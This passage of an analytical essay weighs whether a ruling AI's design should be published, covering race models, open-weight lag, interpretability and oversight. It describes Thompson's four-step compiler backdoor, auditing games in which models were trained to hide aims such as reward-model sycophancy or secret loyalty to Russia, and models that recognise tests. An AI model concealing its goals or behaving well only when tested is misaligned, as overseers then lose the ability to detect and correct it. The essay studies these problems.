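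For the long term, he asks how openness affects two problems. The control problem is how to make an AI do what its designers intend, and the political problem is how to get those who control it to use it for the common good. If everyone has the same algorithms, the leader's only advantages are computing power and data, so pausing would put its lead at risk. In a close race, a team that took another six months to build and test the controls for a working system would probably lose its lead to someone less careful. So would a team whose safe AI ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

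However, outsiders who can study a system may do more to make it safer than to make it more capable. Bostrom suggests that developers can easily fool themselves about safety because they get less objective feedback about it than about what the system can do. He is less convinced that many AIs would keep one another in check. If developers all start from the same published code, their systems may all have the same flaw.

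On the political problem, Bostrom argues that openness keeps the race close and so makes it less likely that one small group captures the future, which he considers attractive. But openness also makes a singleton less likely, which he says "might be catastrophic". These effects are separate because a singleton could express the wishes of billions of people. Someone can oppose rule by a small group and still want the world to be able to act as one, for instance to stop the release of an engineered organism against which there is no defence. Anyone who wants a benevolent singleton therefore has a reason to be wary of open development, even if they trust nobody in particular to build it.

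Openness could even help a small group win. In a simple model from one of Bostrom's notes, building an AI requires finding several key ideas. A lone researcher has a 10 per cent chance of finding any given idea in the time available, while a team of ten has a 65 per cent chance. If the AI needs five ideas and everyone works in secret, the team is nearly 12,000 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. If four of the ideas are already public, the team is only 6.5 times as likely to succeed. But when computing power is the bottleneck, publishing the ideas favours whoever already has the money to buy computers.

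Bostrom tentatively concludes that openness about code and science hurts humanity's chances of long-term survival more than it helps them. The case for openness is stronger for someone who cares mainly about people alive today. Almost 1 per cent of them die each year, so they gain more from getting a beneficial AI sooner and from having its benefits widely shared.

He also notes that a project could start open and close later, much as Sutskever proposed. Early results would have spread by the end anyway, so publishing them makes little difference. But if a project keeps the option of closing, its present openness doesn't commit it to sharing advanced AI. A post published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, similarly argues that complete secrecy and complete openness both look bad, and that a project can compromise by being open in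 some respects and closed in others.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the racing argument mathematically. *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

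A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number µ represents how much capability matters compared with taking risks. When µ is small, taking risks improves a team's chances more than capability does.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All of them then choose the same safety level *s*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e* more to it than a rival's win. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The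 gain and loss balance when *se*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*en*).

The table gives the results for all three cases. Here *x* is the winning team's capability, Δ is its lead over the second team, and *K* is short for *e*(*n* − 1) + 1. Safety can't go above 1.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(*en*) | 1 − µ/(*en*) if µ < *en*, otherwise 0 |
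| Only its own | *x*/*K* | 1 − *n*µ/((*n* + 1)*K*) if µ < *K*, otherwise *K*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)µⁿ) |
| Everyone's | Δ/*e* | 1 − µ/((*n* + 1)*e*) if µ < *e*, otherwise the same plus (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/((*n* + 1)*e*µⁿ) |

If two teams with *e* = 1 and µ = 2 have capabilities of 1.4 and 1.0, and each knows only its own capability, each sets its safety at half its capability, 0.7 and 0.5. The stronger team wins by 0.7 to 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 30 per cent.

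If the teams can see each other's capability, the stronger team can no longer keep its safety at 0.7, because the weaker one could drop its own to just under 0.3 and win. With enmity at 1, the weaker team prefers a 30 per cent chance of success to letting its rival succeed. The stronger team therefore has to cut its safety to 0.4, the size of its lead, so that its rival could win only by taking no precautions at all, which would gain it nothing. The chance of disaster doubles to 60 per cent.

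If the weaker team's capability were 0.2, knowing this would reassure the leader. With a lead of 1.2, it could take every precaution and still win, so the risk would fall from 30 per cent to zero. With these values of *e* and µ, knowing the rival's capability raises the risk whenever the rival is more than half as capable as the leader. Averaged over every possible pair of teams, the risk is zero when neither team knows any capabilities, 33 per cent when each knows only its own, and 42 per cent when each knows both. The average is highest in the last case because the risk in lopsided races can't fall below zero, so they don't fully offset the added risk in close ones.

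Knowing rivals' capabilities can also reduce the risk. With *e* and µ both at 0.5, the risk is 78 per cent when teams know only their own capabilities and 67 per cent when they know everyone's. It is lowest, at 50 per cent, when they know no one's, including their own. Bostrom cites the model as showing that transparency about capabilities would make a race more dangerous even if it revealed nothing about design. That is true when the alternative is complete ignorance, but not always when teams already know their own capabilities.

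Publishing a design would let more teams enter the race, as well as changing what the teams know. With *e* = 1, µ = 2 and no knowledge of capabilities, going from two teams to five raises the risk from zero to 60 per cent. Shared code would also narrow the differences in capability, which has much the same effect as lowering µ. But Armstrong and colleagues suggest that sharing technologies and discoveries could build trust and so reduce enmity. With five teams, enmity would have to fall from 1 to 0.4 to bring the risk back to zero.

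*OpenAI makes humanity less safe* applied this kind of reasoning to a real company. OpenAI had become a credible competitor to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and by sharing its results it was making more competitors possible, some perhaps less committed to safety.

Bostrom thinks that letting outsiders study a system may correct its developers' overconfidence about safety, but the model leaves out this benefit. The teams in the model always know how to be safe and differ only in how much speed they will give up for safety. If the greater danger is that a careful team misunderstands its own system, the model can't show whether that team should publish.

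### How long secrecy protects a lead

These arguments assume that a secretive project can stay ahead long enough to use the time well. The delay before open-weight models catch up with closed ones gives some idea of how long such a lead lasts. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well as a given open model and the day the open model's weights were released. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship models were two to six months behind at release.

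Other measurements give similar figures. On an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. On 70 narrow hacking tasks, AISI found that two open models matched closed ones released four and five months earlier. The lag in its 2025 evaluations was six to ten months. On simulated attacks against whole networks, the lag was about seven months. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with secret questions. The longer figure may be more accurate, because developers can't tune their models to questions they have never seen.

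A lead of a few months is short compared with the six months of control work in Bostrom's example. A company that stopped for that long could find its public models overtaken by free ones, and its closed rivals are presumably even closer. This gives Hibbard's side some support, because secrecy keeps a capability from Dr. Amoral for months rather than decades, and progress has so far been gradual enough for others to follow.

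The figures may understate what secrecy can do, though. As Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Rivals can also learn from closed models that are on sale. @IT reports that in July 2026 the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies had improperly "distilled" American models, or trained their own models on the outputs. A project that sold and announced nothing would give away less. And in a hard takeoff, three months might be enough for the leader to make its position permanent.

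### Once a singleton rules

Alexander and Bostrom both write about a time when several groups could still build the decisive system. Neither discusses whether a system that already rules should publish its design, and several of their objections look different in that case.

A singleton can by definition stop any rival, so Dr. Amoral could read the plans and still be unable to launch one. The singleton would have no competitor to outrun, and could pause for six months or run a hundred times slower if safety required it. The racing argument should then lose force, along with the part of the misuse argument that concerns rival superintelligences.

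A singleton that stays in power because nobody else knows how it works would lose that power by publishing its design. One that controls the supply of advanced chips could publish with much less risk. But if the design were efficient enough to run on ordinary computers, the singleton would have to monitor all of them, and its openness might then depend on mass surveillance.

An attacker who wants to hijack or break a singleton doesn't need to build a rival. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an October 2026 finding that shows how public code can help such an attacker. Firefox's developers publish their repairs before users receive them, and the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned such repairs into working attacks on six releases of the browser. If the singleton's weights were published, an attacker with enough computing power could also run a private copy and try inputs until one worked.

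A singleton could avoid the Firefox problem by installing each repair before publishing it, since it would have no scattered users waiting for an update. It could also restrict who may run full copies. But attackers could still find flaws before anyone else does. Defenders of openness answer that well-meaning readers will look for the same flaws, as they do in other published software. However, a browser's makers can repair the damage after a break-in, whereas someone who captured a singleton would also gain its power to prevent repairs. The objection that publishing helps attackers therefore becomes stronger once a singleton rules. A bad ruler would also find this objection the most convenient, because a flaw that lets in a saboteur might be the only way for people to stop a ruler that had turned against them.

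People could also use a published design to game the rules without breaking anything, as Volkswagen did with the official emissions test. Someone who knew exactly what the Sysop counted as an illegal operation might assemble a weapon from steps that were each allowed. CEV would give strong, clear wishes extra weight, so a movement that knew the formula might train its members to want things more strongly.

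Legal systems have the same problem and publish their laws anyway, because people can't obey rules they don't know. Tax authorities typically publish the tax code but not how they choose which returns to audit. A singleton could likewise publish its goals and rules but withhold the exact thresholds it uses to detect cheating. A system that understood people well should also be harder to fool than an emissions test. The objection justifies keeping some details secret, at least for a time, but not the whole design.

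A project might therefore stay closed while it could still lose the race, and publish once it had won. Bostrom observes that it may be easier to go from closed to open than the reverse, which seems to favour this order. But nobody could hold a singleton to a promise to publish later, so the promise would depend entirely on the winner's good faith. People would also read the design too late to refuse it. They could still act on what they learned before the launch, but that is when publishing the code is most dangerous. The project's goals and the way it makes decisions would help its rivals least of the things it could disclose then.

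## Whether a published design lets outsiders check the system

Publishing a singleton's design is worth the danger only if readers can learn from it whether the system is benevolent. Hibbard's case for open source assumes they can, at least well enough to catch a self-serving designer. This requires that the running system match the published design, that someone be able to understand it, that someone notice what is wrong with it, and that the system not change after they inspect it. Any of these conditions can fail on its own. Since there is no singleton to examine, the evidence comes mostly from ordinary software and today's language models.

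### Whether the running system is the published one

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how badly published code can mislead its readers. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described a way to break into a computer that leaves no trace in any source code. It relies on the compiler, which programmers often write in the very language it compiles, so that each new version has to pass through the old one. The method has four steps:

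1. Alter the compiler so that whenever it compiles the Unix login program, the result also accepts a second password that only the attacker knows.
2. Add another alteration that recognizes the source code of the compiler itself and inserts both alterations into it.
3. Compile this doctored compiler and install it as the official one.
4. Delete both alterations from the source code.

From then on, the doctored compiler turns clean compiler source code into another doctored compiler, and the login program stays open to the attacker. Someone could read every line of both programs' source code and find nothing wrong. Thompson concluded that no amount of inspecting source code protects people who run code they did not create themselves. He added that an attacker could do the same at lower levels, down to the instructions inside the hardware, where it would be even harder to detect.

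A reader's note on Thompson's lecture points to a countermeasure in a PhD dissertation. It usually requires a second compiler of unrelated origin. The examiner uses the second compiler to compile the first compiler's clean source code, then uses the result to compile that source code again. If the first compiler has not been tampered with, the final file should match, bit for bit, the file the first compiler produces from its own source code. The test misses tampering only if both compilers have been tampered with in the same way.

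Programmers make a similar comparison for ordinary software, using what they call reproducible builds. They remove anything that varies between machines, such as the date, from the compiling process, so that anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical file. Volunteers can then compile the program themselves and compare fingerprints, which are short numbers computed from a file that change if the file does.

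This works less well for an AI model, because training takes the place of the compiler and is hard to repeat exactly. Outsiders can confirm that two copies of the weights are identical, but they usually can't confirm that the published code and data produced those weights. A developer could therefore plant a behaviour during training and omit the relevant data from the published set, much as in Thompson's last step.

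Matching files also don't prove which file a distant machine is running. Engineers try to solve this with hardware attestation. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into a chip. When the machine starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software it loads and signs it, and outsiders compare the signed fingerprint with that of the published version. This would answer Kitcat's complaint that voters can't tell which program runs on election day, as long as they trust the chip. But a singleton would probably control the chip factories, and it could have them make chips that sign any fingerprint it chooses. Attesting one machine also reveals nothing about any other machine.

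People with their own copy of the weights and enough computing power could also check the system by repeating some of its decisions and comparing the results. Suppose that a hidden second system makes one decision in 1,000, and that each of these would show up as a mismatch. An examiner who repeats *n* decisions chosen at random will find at least one mismatch with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which reaches 95 per cent at about 3,000 decisions. This number is the same whether the system makes a million decisions a day or a trillion, so the check would be practical even for a world government. The system's operation must be open as well as its design, because examiners need the inputs and the results and have to choose the sample themselves. The check would almost certainly miss a hidden system that its makers were saving for one decisive occasion.

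### Whether anyone can read the weights

Even if outsiders have the right weights, examining them is very different from reading code, as Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside AI models, first hoped that each artificial neuron would stand for one concept, but they found that concepts were spread across combinations of neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Since 10,000 neurons form about 50 million pairs, a network can represent far more concepts than it has neurons.

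Researchers used smaller AIs to map these combinations and at first had some success. By 2024 and 2025 the maps looked much less reliable. Teams that mapped the same model got different results, and a combination that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that the field had misread its evidence and that neurons are fairly tidy. The blogger Zvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes Cammarata's preliminary estimate that roughly 90 per cent of the neuron responses examined in one open model, Qwen3-32B, have one main function. Zvi considers this an important result but doesn't think it means that interpretability will soon be solved. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, adds that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the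 techniques would work on models whose architecture is secret. This is a modest argument for publishing designs, because outsiders can at least test the techniques on open models.

Even a complete list of what each neuron does would leave much about the system unexplained. Someone could know the duties of every clerk in a ministry and still not know its policy. With a singleton, people would want to know what goal the parts jointly serve.

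Two of the largest laboratories have stopped treating full understanding as their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by a Google DeepMind team that includes Smith, describes the team's move in 2025 away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" towards problems on which it could make measurable progress. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic, whose team now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

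One of Lindsey's reasons is that examiners may soon learn less from what models write. Models now do more of their thinking outside their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If the trend continues, publishing a system's stated reasons will reveal less about its real ones, and access to its internals will matter more. The tools for examining those internals are improving, but Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

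One of the newer tools translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with an activation *h*, the list of numbers inside the model at one point as it processes a text. One copy of the model turns *h* into a written explanation. A second copy, which gets only the explanation, tries to reconstruct the numbers, producing *ĥ*. Training rewards the pair for making the squared distance between *h* and *ĥ* small. The researchers score the result as

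1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

so a pair that always guessed the average activation would score 0 and a perfect pair would score 1. Theirs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This procedure doesn't directly reward explanations for being true or even readable. The text has to carry information about the activation only because the second copy has nothing else to work from. To test whether the explanations describe something the model uses, the researchers took a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to be planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit". They edited the explanation to be about a mouse, converted the change back into numbers and added it to the model's activations. The rhyme changed about half the time.

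The explanations also contain made-up details. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one that attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that didn't include it. A reader can catch an invented quotation by checking the text, but an invented motive is much harder to detect. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods. An outside examiner would need the same kind of corroboration to accuse a singleton of having bad aims or to clear it.

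### Auditing models that have secrets

Auditing games offer the most direct evidence about whether examiners can find bad aims. Researchers train a model to have a hidden aim, and other people or AI agents try to discover it. In the best-known game, which Samuel Marks and colleagues created in 2025, the hidden aim was to get high scores from "reward models", the automatic graders that developers use in training. The model learned from invented documents, including a fake Oxford paper, that all such graders share 52 odd preferences. Some were harmless, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate, but another was scoring answers lower if they tell people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

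*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that investigated the model found its objective. Access to the training data seems to have mattered a great deal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that earlier successes at this task depended crucially on that access, because investigators could trace the strange behaviour back to the documents that caused it.

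Their own experiment repeated the game with AI agents as auditors. Without the training data, agents with the new translation tool found the hidden motive 12 to 15 per cent of the time, while those without the tool succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Agents with access to the documents from the first stage of training often searched for "reward model" and found the fake paper almost at once. But agents with access to the data from every stage did worse than those with only the first-stage data, because they assumed the problem came from later training and mostly searched there. Published training data therefore helps an examiner greatly if they search the right part, but publishing more of it can make that part harder to find.

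Many supposedly open models, including Meta's Llama, don't offer even this. *Trust Issues* (Schneier and Sanders, 2024) contrasts Llama with BLOOM, which a research collaboration developed with freely licensed data and code.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether results from one model would hold for others. They chose 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests, a kind of loyalty that could help someone seize power. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. Covering every combination took 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

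| What the agent could use besides ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many varied raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts that make the model write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings that the model has to continue as its own answer | 51.6% |
| Changes to the model's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

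Publishing weights can help examiners even if they never inspect the weights. The three most successful methods in these figures don't look inside the model, but all three need control over the exact text it processes, including the parts that a chat service normally fills in. Anyone who runs published weights has that control, whereas the owner of a closed system can refuse it.

One of the planted behaviours is especially relevant to a system that can detect when it is being examined. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through conversation, and tools for examining the model's internals didn't help. But when another tool had the model write the user's messages, the model wrote as users who claimed to work for Anthropic. With that clue, the agent found the behaviour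 in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

The results were much worse for models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had then gone through the stronger training against confession. Audits of these models succeeded 22.2 per cent of the time on average across all the tools, and no tool did more than about two percentage points better than ordinary conversation. If audits succeeded independently of one another, it would take 12 to bring the chance of at least one success to 95 per cent, since 1 − 0.778¹² is about 0.95. In practice it would take more, because examiners who use similar tools tend to miss the same things. Still, the gain from repeated audits is a good reason to let many groups try. Sheshadri and colleagues also point out that it is easier to test a suspicion about a model than to come up with the right suspicion.

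These games may be easier than real audits, because narrow training of this kind leaves clear traces that a bad aim that developed gradually might not leave. But the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might do better. A singleton would also be far more capable than any of these targets, so it is hard to know how much of the evidence applies to it.

A capable system might also recognize that it is being tested. In a test of whether Claude would do destructive things while writing code, the explanations Anthropic generated showed signs 16 per cent of the time that Claude suspected a test, although it never said so. The figure was 26 per cent on a well-known set of programming problems, compared with less than 1 per cent in real conversations. A system that can tell tests from real use could behave well only during tests, as Volkswagen's cars did. Examiners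 with their own copy could try many realistic scenarios and look inside it for signs of suspicion. But they could not give the copy real power over the world, which is the situation they would most want to test.

### Whether enough readers find the flaws

The maxim that bugs are found quickly when many people can read the code has a mixed record even for ordinary software. Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability* gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw that entered the security software OpenSSL in 2011. The code was public, hundreds of thousands of web servers relied on it, and thousands of skilled computer scientists worked with it regularly, but nobody reported the flaw until 2014.

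In April 2026, Zvi reported in *AI #163* that Claude Mythos had discovered critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. In October, security researchers using AI found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that is used by a large share of the world's websites and whose code had been public for many years. These cases show that publication alone had not led people to read the code carefully enough. They also strengthen Hibbard's argument for the future, because an outsider with a good AI model can now have it examine every line.

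But the outsider needs a good enough model. A singleton might well be the most capable system, and could decide which other systems people may run. Its examiners would then have to use weaker tools or ask the singleton to help investigate itself.

People also agreed about what OpenSSL was supposed to do, so once someone pointed out the flaw, nobody defended it. Readers of a singleton's design could notice the same feature and disagree about whether it was a flaw. Hibbard and Yudkowsky disagreed in this way about an AI that learned to recognize happiness from faces.

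### Published numbers that nobody explained

Some of the most widely used numbers in cryptography were under suspicion for 26 years even though they were public. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that now help secure much of the internet's traffic. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, had supplied a starting number, or seed, for each curve. A scrambling function turned the seed into one of the curve's parameters. The function makes it impractical to choose a weak curve first and work backwards to a seed, but someone could still try seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness only they knew about. If one curve in a million had such a weakness, a few million attempts would almost certainly find one.

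Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) notes that NIST published the seeds without explaining where they came from. Suspicion grew after Edward Snowden's leaks linked the NSA to the weakening of cryptographic standards. According to Inc. Russia, the researcher Steve Weis asked for the records in 2018. NIST said it had no documentation, and the NSA stopped replying. Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician who provided the seeds, said in 2015 that he had made them from a joke phrase. He couldn't prove it, and he died in 2023.

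In October 2026 a Claude model found a different origin for the seeds in under half an hour. They came from an ordinary 1990s random number generator that someone had started from the computer's clock. For P-256, one of the most widely used curves, the clock read 16 August 1997, and the published seed was the generator's 1,842nd attempt. news.at's *P-256 und die NSA* reports that the calculation reproduces all 160 bits of the seeds, and that Anthropic published the code so anyone can repeat it.

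This makes a deliberate weakness much less likely. A 160-bit seed has about 10⁴⁸ possible values, but a clock that counts seconds gives only about 32 million starting points in a year. According to news.at, the published seed was the first attempt from its starting point that gave a valid curve, so someone free to choose any moment in that year could have picked from at most 32 million curves. That is far too few to find a one-in-a-trillion weakness, but enough to find a one-in-a-million weakness. Nobody has explained the seed of one curve or the starting points for calculations on four others, and Inc. Russia reports that the model could not produce an explanation of why the program had skipped some suitable candidates.

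Mathematicians could study the curves for all those years, but the suspicion was about how someone had chosen them, and checking that required a record of the choice. An AI model's published weights are also numbers with no individual explanation, and there are billions of them. For a singleton, a reliable record of where the weights came from might ease suspicion more than the weights would.

### A system that keeps changing

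An examiner's conclusions apply only to the version they examined. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, point out that some systems update their rules after every decision, so any disclosure is immediately obsolete. Even with the code and the data, an outsider could not reproduce such a system's behaviour without knowing exactly when and how it had interacted with the world.

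The problem would be far worse for a singleton that improved itself. If it made 1,000 improvements a day, Yudkowsky's figure, and a team of experts needed a week to examine each one, 7,000 teams would have to work in parallel to keep up. They would also have to consider how the improvements affected one another. Goertzel's AI Nanny would be easier to follow, because its inhibitions against changing itself would keep a published design accurate for longer.

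The proof that Yudkowsky hoped for, that an AI would keep its goals however often it rewrote itself, would avoid this problem and could also help outsiders. In a formal language, each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a fairly small program can check every step. Strangers can then accept a result without following the argument, as they could in November 2026, when computers checked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. They still need to understand the statement that the program has checked and trust the program itself, to which Thompson's warning also applies.

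The difficult part of proving a system benevolent is stating what must be proved. Mathematicians have agreed on the statement of the Riemann hypothesis for more than a century, but nobody has an accepted formula for human good. A proof checker would accept a valid proof whether the definition it used was good or bad. Even "the system will never kill anyone" would require a mathematical description of persons, deaths and causes that covered every case the system might meet.

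It is also impossible to build a checker that can examine any program's text and correctly predict whether the program will ever launch a weapon. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs it on a copy of the program's own text, launches the weapon if the answer is "never", and does nothing otherwise. The checker would be wrong about this program whichever answer it gave. This doesn't rule out proving that a particular system is friendly, because a careful designer can choose to build one for which a proof exists. But a singleton's makers can't publish just any design and expect the public to work out what it will do.

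In the dispute between Legg and Yudkowsky, Hibbard held that nobody can prove anything about an AI's intentions without also proving what it will achieve in the physical world. This claim seems too strong. A programmer can prove that a chess program always plays the move its evaluation ranks highest without proving that it will ever win a game. Similarly, a proof might show that an AI always chooses the action it expects to be best for people, although its expectations could be badly mistaken.

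Hibbard is right, however, that the AI's goals would exist as physical states of a machine. A hardware fault or an attacker could change them, so any proof about the AI's intentions holds only if the hardware works as described. People who live under a singleton also care about what happens to them as well as what it intends, so even if Yudkowsky succeeded completely, he would prove only half of what "benevolent" means here.

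Proof might be more useful for narrower promises that people can state exactly. For example, designers might prove that the system's code can't change without signatures from seven of ten named institutions, or that a valid shutdown order always stops it, assuming the hardware works. These properties would make the powers that people kept over the system more dependable, though they wouldn't make it a good ruler.

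### Checking without publishing everything

Kroll and colleagues wrote about systems that choose which taxpayers to audit or who gets a visa. They argue that disclosing source code is often neither sufficient nor necessary to show that such a system is fair. It is insufficient partly because most people can't read code, and even experts often can't predict from it what a program will do. For machine learning, the code shows how the system learns but not the rule it learned. However much an authority publishes, a person may still wonder whether it used the published rule in their case.

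They consider testing from outside a poor substitute, because looking only at a system's inputs and outputs is the weakest method computer scientists have for understanding software. They also reject complexity as an excuse, since choosing to use a system that nobody can interpret is itself a design decision. Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, likewise argues against the criticism that black-box software makes the logic of critical decisions inscrutable.

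Their alternative is to build a system so that it can prove it followed the rules. The basic standard, which they call procedural regularity, is that an authority announces its rules and applies them consistently. The authority should fix the rules before it knows whom they will affect. Every decision should be reproducible from the rules and the facts, and no interested party should control any random choice. Their tools include software verification, cryptographic commitments, zero-knowledge proofs and fair methods of making random choices.

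To make a commitment, the authority writes down its rule and publishes only a fingerprint of it. Nobody can work out the rule from the fingerprint or find a different rule that matches. The authority can then give the person affected by each decision a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule produced that decision. The proof doesn't reveal the rule or anyone's private data. A court could later demand the rule and compare it with the fingerprint.

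Kroll and colleagues apply these ideas to the lottery the US State Department uses to award some visas. Publishing the lottery's program would not show that officials had run it only once, and they could rerun it until a favoured applicant won. Officials could not pick the result if they had to commit to their inputs in advance and independent parties then supplied part of the randomness. The NSA could have avoided decades of suspicion in a similar way, by announcing how it would generate its seeds and letting outsiders choose the starting number.

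For a singleton, commitments would help with two of the objections to openness. They would let people confirm that the same rules applied to everyone, including the system's makers, without giving rivals the design or exposing the models of people's minds that CEV might require. But as Kroll and colleagues acknowledge, procedural regularity doesn't guarantee that the rules are good. A tyrant could commit to a cruel rule and prove that it applied the rule consistently.

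Someone would still have to examine the rules, but it doesn't have to be everyone. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, they can see unreleased versions of models and unpublished source code and training data. Zvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect what readers can judge.

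Zvi welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, promised in September. An arrangement like this lets outsiders examine the design while keeping it away from Dr. Amoral. But OpenAI chose the four groups itself, and a singleton that chose its own examiners could pick lenient ones.

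## Whether open governance can take the place of an open design

If outsiders learn so little from a published design, they may do better to watch the people who set the system's goals. The code could stay closed as long as everyone could see who those people were, how they made decisions and what they had decided before. Most people already judge a central bank this way. Few can follow its economic models, but anyone can look up its mandate, the members of the committee that sets interest rates and often how each of them voted.

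### The case for watching the people

Anyone who can read can follow a list of names, votes and reasons, so publishing one comes closer than publishing source code to meeting the German judges' demand that citizens be able to check an election without specialist knowledge. It is also safer, because Dr. Amoral can't use the minutes of a meeting about a superintelligence's values to build one. A public record of what designers and their funders do also seems to address Hibbard's argument about corruption directly.

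OpenAI's leaders once took a similar position. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, argues that people around the world should decide democratically on the bounds and defaults of AI systems. It proposes an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect any project above a certain size, require audits and restrict how developers deploy their systems. It doesn't offer to publish the code of the most powerful systems. The three admitted they did not yet know how to design the democratic process.

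Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gives a more detailed version of this argument in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He used to think openness would only intensify the race. He now thinks rivals are racing about as hard as they can anyway, and that foreign governments will find out what a secret project is doing even if its own country's public doesn't. The Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project while most of Congress was still unaware of it.

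He expects that, by default, an AGI would exist for months while a few dozen people worked out whether anyone could trust it. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. He lists some of the questions they would face. Should the AI always be honest, or lie when that serves the greater good? Whose side should it take if the company and the government disagree? If a redesign would make its thoughts easier to monitor but take time and reduce performance, should they go ahead?

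Kokotajlo wants the public to know what the latest systems can do and to be able to watch and criticize the people answering these questions, while the weights stay out of terrorists' reach. Companies would publish their best internal test scores and maintain a public "safety case", a written argument that they are not endangering anyone, which their own employees could criticize freely. They would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally. He estimates that 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower would go into examining the safety case, though he concedes that the same small group would still make the decisions.

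A commenter on the post doubts that publicity would help. The commenter argues that the US government would probably seize the project if developers announced that they were about to decide what a superintelligence should value, and that nobody has a reliable way to combine the wishes of all humanity. The first objection is weaker than it seems, because Kokotajlo expects the White House to know the secret already. The public would be the main party that didn't know. The second objection is a serious problem for any open procedure, and publishing the procedure doesn't solve it.

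Kokotajlo's plan also goes further than open governance. His ten thousand researchers would test the system itself, so even though he defends closed weights, he doesn't want people to rely only on the record of decisions.

### What a record of decisions leaves out

One of Kokotajlo's footnotes classifies the ways an AI's goals can go wrong, and it helps to show how much open governance could catch. The system might:

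- end up with goals that its makers never chose;
- have the right goals, but lose them in circumstances its makers didn't foresee;
- understand the goals a little differently from its makers, in a way that later turns out to matter;
- have exactly the goals its makers intended, with disastrous side effects;
- have exactly the goals its makers intended, when the makers were selfish or reckless.

Open governance is well suited to the last of these, because people can see who the makers are and what they asked for. It should also help with side effects, since outsiders can work out the consequences of a published goal, as Cederborg did with Bostrom's imaginary parliament. But it would do little about the first three. The council in charge might honestly and accurately record the good goal it meant to give the system, while the system pursued a different one.

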